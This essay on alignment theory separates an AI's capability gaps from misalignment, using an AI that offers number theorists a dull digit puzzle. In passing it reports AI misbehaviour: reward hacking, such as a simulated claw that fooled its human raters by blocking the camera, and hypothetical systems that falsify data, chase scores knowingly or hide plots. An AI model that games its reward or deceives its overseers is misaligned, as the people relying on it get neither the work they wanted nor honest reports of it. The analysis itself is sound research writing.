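# Capability gaps and misalignment: an AI that cannot judge what people find interesting versus an AI that pursues harmful goals

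## What is the difference between not understanding and not caring?

An AI system can fail the people it works for because it lacks a skill or knowledge that the job needs, which is a capability gap, or because it is pursuing something other than what they want, which is misalignment. A system can have a capability gap whatever its goals are. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a misaligned system as one that is "not trying to do what we want it to do". People often confuse the two failures, partly because they can look the same from outside. Mathematics is a good place to distinguish them, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, which makes the remaining complaints easier to see. When AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026, mathematicians still disagreed about whether the results were interesting, or even readable.

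Suppose a number theorist asks an AI system for a theorem that people in the field would want to read. The system replies that 8712 (4 × 2178) and 9801 (9 × 1089) are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals, apart from palindromes and numbers that end in zero. A program can confirm this in a fraction of a second by checking all nine thousand four-digit numbers. But most number theorists would not find the theorem interesting, because it depends on the arbitrary choice to write numbers in base ten, and it is hard to see what else in number theory would follow from it.

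A system that gives number theorists a digit puzzle may not understand what they like. Perhaps it has learned that they enjoy surprising facts about whole numbers, and it offers the puzzle in good faith as one of those. Or perhaps it knows they would prefer a theorem about how the primes are distributed, but it offers the puzzle because that is easier to prove and still raises its score from a program that counts correct theorems.

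"Knows" and "aims" can describe a machine without implying that it has feelings. A system knows what number theorists like if it can use that information, for instance to predict which of two theorems they would rather read. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) offers a test for aims: a system has a goal if it consistently chooses what to do by predicting whether the choice will lead to some favoured outcome. The paper leaves open how far the neural networks of the time planned in this way. A system "does not care" about number theorists, then, if its choices do not depend on whether number theorists get what they want.

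Knowing and aiming can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Aims to give number theorists a theorem they want to read | Aims at something else, such as a high score |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows what they want to read** | Returns a theorem they want to read, if it can prove one | Returns the digit puzzle because it is quick and scores well: misalignment |
| **Does not know what they want to read** | Returns the digit puzzle, expecting them to like it: capability gap | Returns the digit puzzle because it scores well, and could not have picked a better theorem anyway: both failures |

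The well-meaning system with poor taste and the knowledgeable system that is chasing a score return the same theorem with the same proof, so nobody could tell them apart by reading the page. But if both were given a list of fifty theorems that number theorists love, with an explanation of why, the well-meaning system should do better next time, while the score-chasing one would have no reason to behave differently because it already knew all of this.

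The table leaves out other capability gaps, such as that of a system that knows exactly what number theorists want and tries to supply it, but cannot find a proof. It also doesn't show that a wrong aim can go unnoticed. If the scoring program happens to favour the theorems that number theorists like, the score-chasing system will return a good theorem, and nobody will have reason to complain until the score and the number theorists' preferences diverge. Ngo and colleagues make the general point that systems may appear aligned when they are not.

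The answer also depends on whose wishes count. If the company that built the score-chasing system wanted only a long list of correct theorems, the system is doing what the company wants, and the number theorist's disagreement is with the company.

### Reward and proxies

Developers can build a system that pursues a high score without intending to. They typically make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and in doing so learns a great deal about the world and about people. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the reward comes from human feedback, people judge a sample of answers and a second model learns to imitate their judgements so that it can score the rest.

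Developers cannot express "advances number theory" as a number, so they reward something they can measure, such as a rater's approval or whether a program accepts a proof as correct, and hope that it correlates with what they want. This measurable stand-in is called a proxy. Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that was supposed to learn from human feedback to grab a ball. It learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so the human supervisors thought it had grabbed the ball and rewarded it. Similarly, language models have produced text that scored very well under a learned reward function but badly with human raters.

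The claw almost certainly had no notion of what its supervisors wanted, so it would be odd to say that it disregarded their wishes. It belongs in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, where a system has a wrong aim and also doesn't know what people want. A language model, by contrast, has already been exposed to a vast amount of writing about what people want during pretraining. Ngo and colleagues argue that training on human feedback sharpens this knowledge, since a system that understands which behaviour its supervisors are looking for can collect more reward. But the knowledge is as useful for getting a good rating as it is for helping. Ngo and colleagues imagine a system whose developers reward it for novel scientific findings, and which starts falsifying data or p-hacking (trying one analysis after another until something looks publishable). To do this well, it would need a good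 idea of what a real finding looks like. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that a proxy and a system that understands people fairly well are enough to produce the case in the top right-hand corner of the table, where the system knows what people want but aims for something else.

### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Correctness is a tempting proxy in mathematics because a computer can check it. The best-known tool for this is Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as code, called a formal proof. *ProofBridge* (2025), a paper on translating ordinary proofs into Lean, explains how this works. The writer supplies a series of steps called tactics, each of which changes the list of goals still to be proved, while Lean assembles a complete proof. When no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks that proof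 against the axioms of Lean's logic. Because the kernel is small, mathematicians have to trust very little code.

If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the statement as coded. According to *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the kernel "only checks proofs, not statements", so somebody still has to confirm that the code expresses the intended theorem. In the digit puzzle, for example, the Lean version might state that 8712 and 9801 are exact multiples of their reversals but omit the claim that they are the *only* such numbers. Lean would accept a proof of that statement, and the proof would be valid, but the theorem would be much weaker than the one intended.

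The same mistake can happen inside a proof. *FaithSieve* (2026), a study of grading written proofs with Lean, points out that if a written argument goes from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, a formal proof that *a* implies *c* does not establish that either step is valid. The argument may be wrong even if its conclusion is right.

Even if the translation is faithful throughout, mathematicians may be unable to learn anything from the proof. The blog post *Even more on AI and math* distinguishes two purposes of a proof, to make sure that a statement is correct and to give insight into why. Before computers, a proof that served one purpose almost always served the other, since the best way to be sure of a result was to understand it. The computer-aided proof of the four-colour theorem (any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbours match) then left many mathematicians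 uneasy. AI has since produced similar cases. In one, described in *Beauty Is a Trap?*, a mathematician accepted an AI proof as correct but was "repulsed" by its steps.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that a Lean proof without a faithful, readable argument beside it is typically only a proxy for what mathematicians want, which includes understanding. Its example is the Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how the primes are distributed. Much of the interest in the problem came from a belief that the ideas in a proof would be useful elsewhere in mathematics, and hardly anyone will extract those ideas from millions of lines of code. The paper acknowledges that knowing only whether a statement is true or false can be useful.

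A theorem can be true, its formal statement faithful and its proof easy to follow, and it can still be no more interesting than the digit puzzle. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a thought experiment by the mathematician Daniel Litt, who imagines a library, written by superintelligent AIs, that holds every possible proof. Litt offers the library as part of an optimistic picture of AI, but it also shows how little correctness helps a reader choose, since every volume is correct. Choosing takes a judgement of interestingness, meaning how much a problem, theorem or proof is worth a particular person's attention. A schoolteacher looking for a puzzle for a class of eleven-year-olds, for example, might be delighted with the digit puzzle about 8712 and 9801.

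A developer who rewards a system for every theorem that Lean accepts is using a proxy that an invalid proof is very unlikely to satisfy, but that doesn't measure whether anyone wants the proof. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* shows how the work is divided when people keep that second judgment. The authors used an AI assistant, Claude Code, to help write the Lean code, and they reviewed the formal statements themselves to check that these matched their original results. They think the effort that Lean saves on line-by-line checking can go into judging whether a result is significant and its proof insightful.

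### Misalignment is not the same as harm

The digit puzzle wastes a few minutes of a number theorist's time whether the system misjudged what the field finds interesting or was chasing a score. Misalignment concerns what a system aims at, while the amount of damage depends on other things, such as what the system can do and what people have put it in charge of.

A wrong goal can be harmless. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy environment from earlier work in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key in sight was a good policy. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it kept skilfully collecting keys, though it had no use for most of them. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If the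 agent had failed to reach either keys or boxes, that would have been capability misgeneralization, in which a system becomes incompetent in conditions unlike those of its training.

An AI can do real damage without having a harmful goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. The paper classifies this under "mistakes", where an AI system causes harm without realising it, and reserves "misalignment" for cases in which the system *knowingly* causes harm against the developer's intent.

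Shah and colleagues use "misaligned" more narrowly than usual because their definition requires harm. A system that knowingly offers number theorists a dull theorem for the sake of a score has a wrong aim, but it would hardly count as misaligned under their definition. This suits their purpose, since they are concerned with harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole. They still separate systems that cause harm unknowingly from those that do so knowingly, because they sort risks by what would prevent them. Against mistakes, they recommend ordinary safety engineering: more capable systems, testing, gradual deployment, and keeping AI out of situations where the stakes are extreme. Against misalignment, they recommend, among other things, monitoring the AI as a security team would monitor an insider it does not trust.

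Not caring is also different from malice. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against taking misaligned behaviour in staged tests as proof that deployed models have malicious objectives. The key-collecting agent had no ill will towards anyone, and a system that fobs people off with easy theorems need not have any either.

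Companies have not settled on where to draw these lines. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, lists "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" as separate categories of risk (OpenAI, 2025). It includes misunderstanding the task under misaligned goals, as when a user asks the assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. This makes some sense, because an assistant that has misread the request is, for the moment, working towards the wrong result. But it may be doing so only because it believes the user wants an empty desktop, in which case asking the user would have saved the files. Another assistant might delete them because an empty desktop scores well, and the user's answer would make no difference to it. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* called "misaligned goals" a bit of a "super-category"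 for this sort of reason, and suggested dividing it by why the model is trying to do the wrong thing.

By contrast, OpenAI's new list of risks puts misaligned goals and execution errors together under "failures originating with GPT". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 version, does say both that models need to understand human intentions and values and that they must remain faithful to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) would have kept misaligned goals and execution errors separate, and suggests four categories of risk instead of OpenAI's three.

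## How does alignment theory separate motive from competence?

Alignment researchers had trouble sorting these failures years before OpenAI did. The best-known approach is to look only at what a system is trying to do. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) called an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", whether or not A succeeds. He noted that this was much narrower than some other definitions, and later named it "intent alignment", the term he used in the AXRP interview.

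Christiano illustrates alignment with a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what a person, H, wants. Christiano considers this assistant aligned with H, even though the assistant may still do the job badly. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction, know too little about the world to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. The assistant might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

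An AI assistant asked to find something interesting for a number theorist could make all four mistakes. It takes "interesting" to mean "surprising". It picks a theorem without knowing that it was published decades ago or that this number theorist can't stand facts about decimal digits. Then, to save time, it writes a program to look for more theorems, and the program selects whatever scores highest.

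Alignment in this sense describes motives, so, as Christiano writes, an assistant who knew everything about H would be a better assistant but no more aligned. By this definition, giving the well-meaning system the list of fifty much-loved theorems would improve its competence but not its alignment.

An aligned system would also try to ask questions when H would want it to, weighing how much the decision matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the interruption would be. It can get this wrong too. The assistant that emptied a user's desktop because it thought the user wanted an empty one may have been aligned but bad at judging when to check.

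Christiano adds that alignment may not mean much for very weak systems, such as an assistant that cannot recognise or communicate with H. Nobody would ask whether Lean's kernel is *trying* to help mathematicians. Rohin Shah gave the similar example of a program that recognises handwritten digits. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Shah thought that probably all deep-learning systems of the time were too weak for talk of motivation to make sense. That is harder to say about a system that can carry out a long mathematical project.

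The definition is also, in Christiano's own words, "extremely imprecise". He thinks it is a mistake to say that a system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet most people are not trying to have as many children as possible. He finds "what H wants" even more troublesome than "trying".

### Two readings of "what H wants"

Philosophers distinguish two ways of reading a sentence about what somebody wants. The forum post *de dicto and de se reference matters for alignment* illustrates them with Jamal, who says he wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county. The de re reading is about the thing itself, so Jamal loves a particular woman, whom he happens to consider the prettiest. The de dicto reading is about the description, so he is a status-seeker who wants only the prettiest girl, whoever she is.

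Christiano intends his definition de dicto. If A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned, because it is trying to do "what H wants" and is wrong only about what that is. On the de re reading, A would be aligned only if it were trying to get oranges.

Suppose number theorists ask a system to prove something interesting, and they would actually enjoy a theorem about how the primes are distributed. A system is aligned de dicto if it aims at whatever they turn out to find interesting, and aligned de re if it aims at theorems about primes. The well-meaning system with the digit puzzle is aligned de dicto but not de re. Now suppose a score-chasing system's scoring program happens to give high scores to theorems about primes, and training has left the system with a settled aim of proving them. That system is aligned de re but not de dicto, since it would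 go on proving them even if every number theorist lost interest.

On the de re reading, the indifferent system therefore counts as better aligned than the well-meaning one. That seems perverse if the aim is to predict which system will respond to correction. But the de re reading does fit a common complaint, since people often object that a result isn't what they wanted and don't much care why.

Christiano accepted that the de re reading would be defensible, but objected that it brings in many problems that he thought less urgent and that probably need different techniques. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, complained that this built a view about priorities into the definition, so that anyone who used the word seemed to endorse that view. Christiano conceded that he shouldn't have put it that way, and that choosing a definition is a bad way to settle which research matters.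 He kept the definition because he still thought the problems were different in kind and wanted to discuss them separately.

Neither reading settles what "wants" means. Christiano told Dai that he meant an idealised want, which is hard to define, and that for him adding "truly" would only be emphasis. Dai replied that most people use the word for what somebody currently thinks they want. The forum post *intent alignment should not be the goal for agi x risk* reproduces a longer list of possible targets from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. An AI could follow a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, or what is morally right.

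A person's intentions, informed preferences and revealed preferences can differ even over a theorem. A number theorist who says "prove something interesting" means to ask for serious mathematics, and might want a different branch of it after another ten years of study. The same person may be unable to leave a digit puzzle alone over lunch, which would suggest a revealed preference for the puzzle.

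### Shah's case for starting with motivation

Shah defended Christiano's definition by comparing two ways to divide the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. In the older approach, which Shah calls definition-optimization, researchers first define the behaviour they want and then work out how to get it. In the formal version, they define a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and build a machine that picks the action with the highest expected number. In the motivation-competence approach, researchers first work out how to build a system that is trying to do what people want, and then make it competent enough to succeed.

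For interesting mathematics, definition-optimization would mean writing down a formula for interestingness and searching for the theorems that score highest on it. Suppose the formula is nearly right but gives slightly too much credit to short, surprising statements. A weak search might still find something worthwhile, but a powerful one will find the theorems that the formula overrates most, such as digit puzzles in one number base after another. Shah calls this danger Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once somebody optimizes for it.

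Shah expected failures of the motivation-competence approach to be less severe. A system that is trying to help can still make mistakes, but he thought these were much less likely to lead to something like human extinction. He also hoped that a slightly imperfect motive wouldn't make a huge difference, though he admitted that this depends on what "slightly" means for a motive.

Shah's other main argument is that people can already be motivated to help each other. It is easy to imagine one person sincerely trying to help another, but very hard to imagine anyone working out the best possible behaviour for achieving another person's goals. For instance, a research student can try to prove something their supervisor will like even when neither of them could write a formula for what the supervisor likes. The approach also lets a system and its user talk to each other, which is awkward if the goal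 has to be complete before the system starts. Researchers had also spent years modelling AI systems as maximizers of expected utility, with many negative results and few positive ones.

Shah also listed drawbacks to separating motivation from competence. "Motivation" had no formalism comparable to expected utility, and hardly anyone had worked on it. Many researchers would also argue that any sufficiently intelligent system ends up behaving like a utility maximizer, so its builders will face the problems of maximizers however they divide the work. Shah didn't find this argument convincing.

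Dai doubted that the urgent problems all lie on the motivation side, since a well-meaning system might do grave harm. Dai also argued that motivation and competence don't separate cleanly. With definition-optimization, researchers who had found a good utility function could use it in one powerful optimizer after another. But if they solved motivation by building a perfect imitation of a kind and helpful human, they would have no obvious way to transfer that kindness to a more capable system.

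Dai imagined the imitation consulting an oracle, a superintelligent machine that answers questions, and carelessly asking a question that sets the oracle working towards something disastrous. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw a disaster. Dai pointed out that the system as a whole was by then no longer trying to do what H wanted. Shah answered that the combined system had no single motivation, so the framework didn't really apply, though if pressed he would call it a failure of motivation. Christiano was willing to apply the framework. He considered the oracle misaligned when it gets such questions, and the combined system misaligned in any situation where the imitation would ask them.

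Christiano's answer is coherent, but it makes alignment depend on the system's situation and on where one draws the boundary of "the system". The assistant that wrote a score-maximizing program to look for theorems raises the same difficulty, because the assistant alone is well-meaning but careless, while the assistant and its program together are trying to maximize a score.

### When the system infers the wrong reward

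Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, raised a sharper challenge. Kosoy's example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches how people behave, works out what reward would explain the behaviour, and then pursues that reward. If its assumptions about people are poor, the system could infer an entirely wrong reward even though it was trying to find out what the user wants all along. Kosoy asked where being wrong about the user's wishes ends and pursuing something unrelated to them begins.

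The example isn't far-fetched. To get from behaviour to wishes, a system needs a model of how the two are connected. The usual model treats people as noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose the better option, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. If *R* is the value that a person places on an option, the standard formula for the chance that they choose A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

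Under this model, someone who chooses A over B nine times out of ten must value A about 2.2 units more than B (the natural logarithm of 9). The speaker in *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says the model can be useful but calls it "completely wrong" about people.

Suppose a system uses this formula to learn what number theorists enjoy reading. It observes that nine times out of ten they pick up a manuscript they have agreed to referee before a paper a friend has recommended. They do this because an editor is waiting, but the formula does not account for duty. The system therefore infers that they enjoy the manuscripts more, even though many are dull, and starts writing hundreds like them.

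Shah replied that it would depend on the details but that, as Kosoy described it, the system was not intent aligned. He was more certain that it wasn't corrigible, which roughly means open to correction by the people it works for. Christiano's shopper, who wrongly buys apples, still counts as aligned, so Shah's concession means that an honest mistake must become a different goal somewhere between that case and an entirely wrong reward. Shah admitted that the boundary was fuzzy but thought that people with all the information about a situation could usually tell which side it fell on. He also agreed that a single action can't show which side a system is on, and suggested that the answer might depend on what the system would do in other situations.

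Dai had asked Christiano a similar question before the post existed. In Dai's example, a system generally inferred its user's wishes well but missed the user's objection to "mindcrime", which means running simulations of minds that suffer. Christiano called this a moral error by an aligned system and contrasted it with a system that secretly plots to kill everyone. The second system keeps its plot secret because it knows that people don't want to die, so it isn't mistaken about their wishes.

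Secrecy, when present, is a good sign of a wrong goal, but the system that writes dull manuscripts has nothing to hide, so Shah's suggestion is more useful here. Suppose the number theorists tell the system about the editor. If it worked out their tastes once and then fixed the result as its goal, it will keep writing, and it seems fair to say that it now has a different goal, even if it came by that goal honestly. If it stops, it was mistaken about what they wanted. Shah later wrote that a system trying to help would be expected to keep an open mind about what the person cares about and continue gathering evidence, which fits this distinction.

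Some systems still fall in between. For example, one might keep learning forever with a formula that cannot represent duty. It would record the number theorists' complaints as noise and become more confident with each new refereeing job. Its designers never told it to stop caring what people want, yet it would be about as hard to correct as the system with the fixed goal. Kosoy concluded that intent alignment depends on both an algorithm and how people interpret it. Shah agreed, but thought that an interpretation could still be good evidence about whether a system is safe.

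Dai suggested a more formal definition that might avoid the need for interpretation. It measures alignment by how much of the physically possible value a system would achieve with unlimited computing power, so a system that would achieve 90% of that value is 90% aligned. The appeal is that unlimited computing power should remove most incompetence and expose the goal. Christiano objected that the definition describes an imaginary run of the system and provides no information about the real one, in which a poor model of human beings can matter a great deal. The definition also wouldn't help with the dull manuscripts, since a system with more computing power would still draw the wrong conclusion.

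Kosoy's own proposal would make it unnecessary to separate motive from competence. Researchers would specify how the system learns, state their assumptions about the world, and then prove a limit on its regret, which is roughly how much worse it does than it could have done. That limit would cover losses from both ignorance and bad motives. Shah doubted that anyone could find assumptions that are both realistic and strong enough for the proof.

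Shah explained his preference for a less ambitious target with an example about coins. Someone tosses a fair coin 21 times, out of sight, and you have to say whether heads or tails came up more often. You could build an easy machine that reports each toss with a 1% chance of error, or try to build a perfect one that you have only an even chance of finishing in time. The easy machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Trying for the perfect one gives it about 75% of the time, if you guess whenever the machine isn't ready. Shah gave this as a reason a less reliable method can be the better choice, but said it was not a realistic model of how to choose between research programmes.

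### Rival meanings of "alignment"

The word "alignment" was in use before Christiano narrowed it. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace its earliest uses to work on highly advanced future AI, including a 2014 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a 2015 piece by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Christiano believed that Russell had chosen the word to name the problem of aligning an AI's values with human values. MIRI at first used "aligned" to describe a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

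Christiano had been writing about "AI control", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Control covers any way of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's, including locking it in a secure box, while alignment means avoiding the difference. He switched to "alignment" in 2017 after MIRI's Rob Bensinger suggested it in an email discussion.

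By then a much broader definition was also in use. An article on the reference site Arbital, which Dai thought was probably by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, used "AI alignment" for the whole study of how to build advanced AI that has good results in the real world, including questions such as how quickly an AI might gain ability. Dai worried that if Christiano said he was optimistic about alignment, readers who had learned the word from MIRI would think he expected to solve far more than he did. Christiano replied that hardly anyone used the broad definition, and that MIRI's original one was practically the same as his. Dai disagreed, arguing that a system that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges isn't pursuing beneficial goals very *reliably*.

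Other researchers then applied the word "alignment" to existing systems. Jha and colleagues sort current usage into three ideals. Under "Task Reliability", a system is misaligned if its output falls short of the most competent output in any respect. They place OpenAI's InstructGPT paper in this category because it described language models as not aligned with their users on the grounds that the models could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. Under "Social Judiciousness", a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable trends in society. Under "Takeover Avoidance", it is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the world.

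The table applies these meanings to the system that offers number theorists a digit puzzle because it sincerely believes they will like it.

| Meaning of "alignment" | Is the well-meaning system misaligned? |
|---|---|
| Intent alignment (Christiano) | No. It is trying to give them what they want. |
| Reliably pursuing beneficial goals (MIRI's early definition) | No, as Christiano reads it. To some degree, as Dai reads it. |
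| Arbital's "total alignment", which requires a system to judge the value of outcomes exactly | Yes. It has misjudged the value of a theorem. |
| Sharing human values, read de re | Yes. It values the wrong theorems. |
| Task Reliability (Jha and colleagues) | Yes. A more competent system would have found a better theorem. |
| Social Judiciousness (Jha and colleagues) | Only if the puzzles do wider damage, for example by swamping journals. |
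| Takeover Avoidance (Jha and colleagues) | No, unless its mistake has become a goal that it pursues to bad effect. |

Christiano noted that people had traditionally read "value alignment" de re, which makes ignorance of human values a form of misalignment. Russell's work does not fit this reading neatly. He and his colleagues at Berkeley developed assistance games, a mathematical model in which a machine starts out not knowing what a person wants and has to learn it while helping. This ignorance is deliberate, and it is the reason the machine pays attention to the person. Shah regarded intent alignment as a generalization of assistance games.

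Popular accounts often use the broader senses. A column in Quanta Magazine reports that alignment researchers see an existential risk in machines' "inability to discern what we really want them to do". A machine with that inability might be perfectly aligned by Christiano's definition. The word "misalignment" already had all these meanings when the Fields medallists used it about mathematics in 2026.

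How alignment is defined can also determine whether research looks like progress. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms caused by incompetence from those caused by "misdirected competence", in which a system does damage because it is good at something. Their example is work to stop language models from making things up. People worried about misinformation have reason to welcome this work, but people worried about a takeover may object unless it comes with specific safeguards, because it also makes a system with bad goals more capable. Teaching a system what number theorists find interesting would divide them in the same way, because it improves Task Reliability without changing intent alignment.

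## Is mathematical interest something an AI could learn, or something people decide?

Teaching a system what number theorists find interesting only makes sense if there is something to learn. If a system could detect that the digit puzzle is dull, one that offers it in good faith has a capability gap. But if number theorists decide what is interesting, as a club decides whom to admit, it is harder to say what the system has failed to know. Mathematicians have defended both positions, and they disagree first about what mathematics is supposed to produce.

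### Theorems as a proxy for understanding

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that the product of mathematics is human understanding. He measured success by whether the work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. He noted that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise that they didn't really want the list. He also objected that the popular picture of mathematics doesn't explain where its questions come from. In that picture, mathematicians start with some structures and axioms and a list of important questions about them, then look for a chain of deductions that settles each question.

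Thurston gave the example of the derivative, which a student can think of as the slope of a tangent, a speed, the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or what the curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. The differences start to vanish once someone writes down a precise definition, but a student who knows only one of these ways of thinking is missing something. On this view, whether a theorem is interesting depends partly on what its readers already understand, so a system that judges interest would have to know about mathematicians as well as mathematics.

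Thurston had a personal stake in the argument. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often forget he was answering an article in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In their reply, *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they wrote that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician as powerful as Thurston should be careful about assuming that what satisfied him would satisfy everyone else.

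If understanding is the product of mathematics, it seems odd that mathematicians award jobs and prizes for theorems. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, offers an explanation in *The fall of the theorem economy*. His reputation rose when he settled the classical *K*(π,1) conjecture for a certain family of groups. He thinks his better work was a pair of definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal, one of which made the proof possible. Proofs are easier to grade objectively than definitions because they are either right or wrong, so the profession rewarded proofs and usually got new concepts along with them. As long as famous conjectures could hardly ever be solved without a new idea, a solution was good evidence of one.

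The computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *Math after AI*, on the blog Windows on Theory, that solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that one has done something both novel and interesting. The solution must be new, or the problem would not have been open. Other people have already shown their interest by trying to solve it, perhaps for a century, so nobody has to read the proof to judge whether the result is interesting. By contrast, nobody had been looking for the result about 8712 and 9801. Barak adds that, with luck, the solution to an open problem will also bring a technique with wider uses.

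Solving a famous problem is therefore a proxy for doing interesting work, and Bessis thinks AI has made it unreliable. A professional mathematician has typically read less than 0.1% of the literature, so the literature must contain a huge number of connections that nobody has noticed. An AI system trained on all of it can solve problems by finding those connections, without coming up with the new concepts that used to come with a solution. Such connections can still be interesting. The high point of Bessis's career, as he remembers it, was discovering that his own favourite definition was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics.

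A system that watched mathematicians to learn what they value might only ever learn a proxy for it. Ethan Sussman, a postdoc at Northwestern University, argues in *Only Anatevka* (2026) that the values mathematicians profess don't match the incentives they have set up. They say their true goal is understanding, but a system that inferred their tastes from hiring decisions could reasonably conclude that they want theorems.

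### Attempts to program interest

Researchers first tried to write rules for mathematical interest by hand. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's program AM (Automated Mathematician) started with a small stock of elementary concepts and combined them into new ones, using rules of thumb and explicit measures of "interestingness" to choose what to explore next. *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024), which surveys such programs, describes AM's mathematical output as limited but credits the program with helping to establish the approach.

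Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It searched for inequalities between numerical properties that held for every graph in its collection. To filter out weak ones, it kept a new inequality only if it gave a sharper bound than all the earlier ones for at least one graph. This sensibly tests whether a conjecture adds information, but not whether graph theorists care about the properties involved.

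Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, worked in several branches of mathematics. *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011) describes how HR builds new concepts by applying rules to tables of examples. To define the prime numbers, a program like this can take a table of whole numbers and their divisors, count the divisors of each number, and keep the numbers that have exactly two. It can also define the numbers divisible by their own number of divisors, such as 12, which has six. To determine which concepts were worth developing, HR again used a formula that people had written.

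Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has suggested a more general measure of interest, which is how much mathematical knowledge a conjecture compresses into a short statement. The theorem of unique factorisation, for example, states that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. From this one sentence you can work out all the divisors of 360 or show that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. The theorem about 8712 and 9801 also sums up a search through nine thousand numbers, but it doesn't help with anything else.

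Compression gives the right answer for this pair, but it can't fully explain mathematical interest. The axioms of set theory fit on a page and almost all of mathematics follows from them, yet few mathematicians find them more interesting than everything else in mathematics. A measure of compression also needs a body of knowledge to compress, and somebody has to choose that body. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, argues that all the usual single measures have obvious counterexamples. In his tests, a combination of features predicted which theorems mathematicians had singled out better than any single feature did.

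In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the formulas. Each formula was a short program that scored mathematical concepts, and the scores guided a search similar to HR's. They kept the formulas that led the search to the most concepts from a list of well-known ones, then had the model improve on them. The resulting formulas beat hand-written ones in elementary number theory and finite fields.

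This is good evidence that a machine can learn a measure of interest that nobody has written down. But the reward was 1 for reaching a concept on the list and 0 for anything else, so leading the search to a beautiful new concept didn't improve a formula's score. People had already decided what counted as interesting when they made the list.

### Does a good prover need taste?

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers thought that proving theorems was so closely tied to judging what is interesting that a program unable to tell interesting statements from boring ones would be extremely limited in what it could prove. In a 2022 Fields Institute talk called *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, he set out to argue against some people's expectation that computers would prove theorems and humans, who have taste, would tell them what to prove.

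Mathematicians find proofs partly by judging which options to ignore. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), Gowers explains that to show every object with property *P* also has property *Q*, he may look for a third property that follows from *P* and leads to *Q*. But *P* has endless consequences, and most of them are useless. Suppose a proof takes twenty steps, with ten plausible options at each, so that there are 10²⁰ possible routes. Someone who can dismiss eight of the ten options at every step has only 2²⁰ routes left, or about a million. Speed is a poor substitute for this skill, because a computer that works a million times faster than a person, but tries every option, can search only six steps deeper.

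The AI systems of 2026 are plainly not "extremely limited". Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported in November that Anthropic had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic and OpenAI then released separate proofs on the same day that VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute a certain quantity from a square grid of numbers, and researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem since the late 1970s. Either these systems can tell promising statements from unpromising ones, or they can prove results like these without that ability.

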